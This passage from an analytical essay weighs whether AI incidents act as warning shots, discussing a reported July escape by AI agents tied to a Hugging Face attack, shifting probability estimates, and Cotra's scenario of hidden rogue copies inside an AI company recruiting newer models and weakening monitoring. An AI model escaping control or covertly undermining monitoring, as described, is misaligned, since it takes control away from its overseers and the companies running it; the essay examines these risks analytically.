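The evidence on backlash is mixed. Robins cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". But Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quotes a reporter who followed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, around Congress and found that Hugging Face had hardly come up. Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model and that he was open to mandatory testing before release, though he preferred to talk about pacing AI rather than slowing it down.

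People can also respond to a danger from AI by wanting more AI. In its report, OpenAI calls for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". This may well be good security advice, since attackers will have these tools too, but it does nothing to slow the development of systems like the ones that escaped. In June, according to Robins, the US government temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models for fear that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks. A government worried mainly about adversaries may protect its own most dangerous systems instead of giving them up.

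The framework's authors concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Their list makes this seem likely, because a single incident has to meet every condition. If each of the eight had an independent 80 per cent chance, all of them would hold only 17 per cent of the time:

0.8⁸ = 0.17

Treating the conditions as independent makes the answer too low, as it does with other long lists of steps. A vivid event is usually a surprising one, and a shocked public gives politicians a reason to find a policy. Several incidents could also succeed where one would fail. If each of five incidents had a separate 17 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 60 per cent. But people may get used to repeated incidents, and later ones would then have less effect. The authors acknowledge that effective rules might also come from many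 smaller steps.

The condition on timing is especially doubtful because agents can improve between an incident and the response to it. OpenAI shut down one family of models within days, but a law, a treaty or a better training method would take much longer. One of the models involved on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI described as its next model, although the company says the two had different final training. Shutting down a model therefore doesn't by itself stop the development of related models.

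### The claim that superintelligence gives no warning

Yudkowsky and Soares are even more pessimistic. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think developers could treat a disaster caused by a weaker system as a reason to build stronger ones. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say we need a more capable AI to defend against pandemics.

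The July attack does not test their claim about superintelligence, because these agents were nowhere near that capable. They accept that weaker systems could fail early in this way. Both they and Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 60 per cent chance that people shut AI down after a near miss, would expect some such incidents, but they disagree about what people would do next.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could trace the probable causes and change the design. AI developers, they say, retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. The response to the Hugging Face attack was somewhat better, because investigators traced the agents' actions almost hour by hour and read much of their written reasoning.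 But they learned more about how the agents had escaped than about how to build a model that wouldn't try to escape.

They also predicted that people would dismiss warnings, because each new escape attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last. The alarm in September suggests that this prediction was too strong. But they argue that a shock leads to action mainly when people in power already want to act, and compare this to how the American government used the September 11 attacks to justify overthrowing a largely unrelated government in Iraq. On that view, the employees' statement and the new public concern matter mostly as preparation for the next incident.

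### How estimates have moved

Robins has revised a figure for one of the later links because of the year's incidents. As an earlier section described, he raised the chance that people identify and stop a misaligned AGI from 20 to 30 per cent. The size of that change shows how strongly he read the evidence. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and his rose from 20/80 to 30/70:

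(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 1.7

He should therefore think the events of the past year about 1.7 times as likely in a world where people could stop such an AI as in one where they couldn't. This update is modest but perhaps still too large. If weak agents would make visible mistakes and get caught in both kinds of world, then catching them gives little reason to favour either. The reactions of officials and companies are better evidence for his view, since a world that could stop a dangerous AI should also take early incidents more seriously.

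Robins also doubled his estimate of the chance that humanity comes close to disaster but avoids it, from 7.28 to 14.58 per cent. Near misses rose from about 16 to 26 per cent of the futures he counts as either a near miss or a disaster. These figures are from before he adjusts for the superforecasters' views, and they include some disasters that involve no hostile AI.

The July attack did far less than $1 trillion of damage, so it does not directly test Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for disempowerment. It is more relevant to his 65 per cent estimate for a high-impact failure. The attack might justify lowering that estimate, because two companies stopped the agents, or raising it, because OpenAI missed so many chances to stop them sooner.

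The lack of a worldwide ban also does not count heavily against Bentham's Bulldog's 60 per cent estimate, because the attack was less serious than the murder or long-running criminal enterprise that he thought might be enough of a warning.

Other writers have become more worried without giving a number for these steps. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a serious loss of control as the default unless society responds, but says that people will probably change course. Its writer had previously put the total risk at between 5 and 15 per cent.

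Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier. She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the odds that humanity loses. She expects that within about six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run inside an AI company without any human knowing. These copies could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more of their work to AI.

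A company would then have to find the copies among vast numbers of legitimate ones, and the longer they stayed hidden, the more of the company's tools they could control. Cotra gives no probability that people would fail, but she is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late, because later agents may hide better and companies may cover up what they find.
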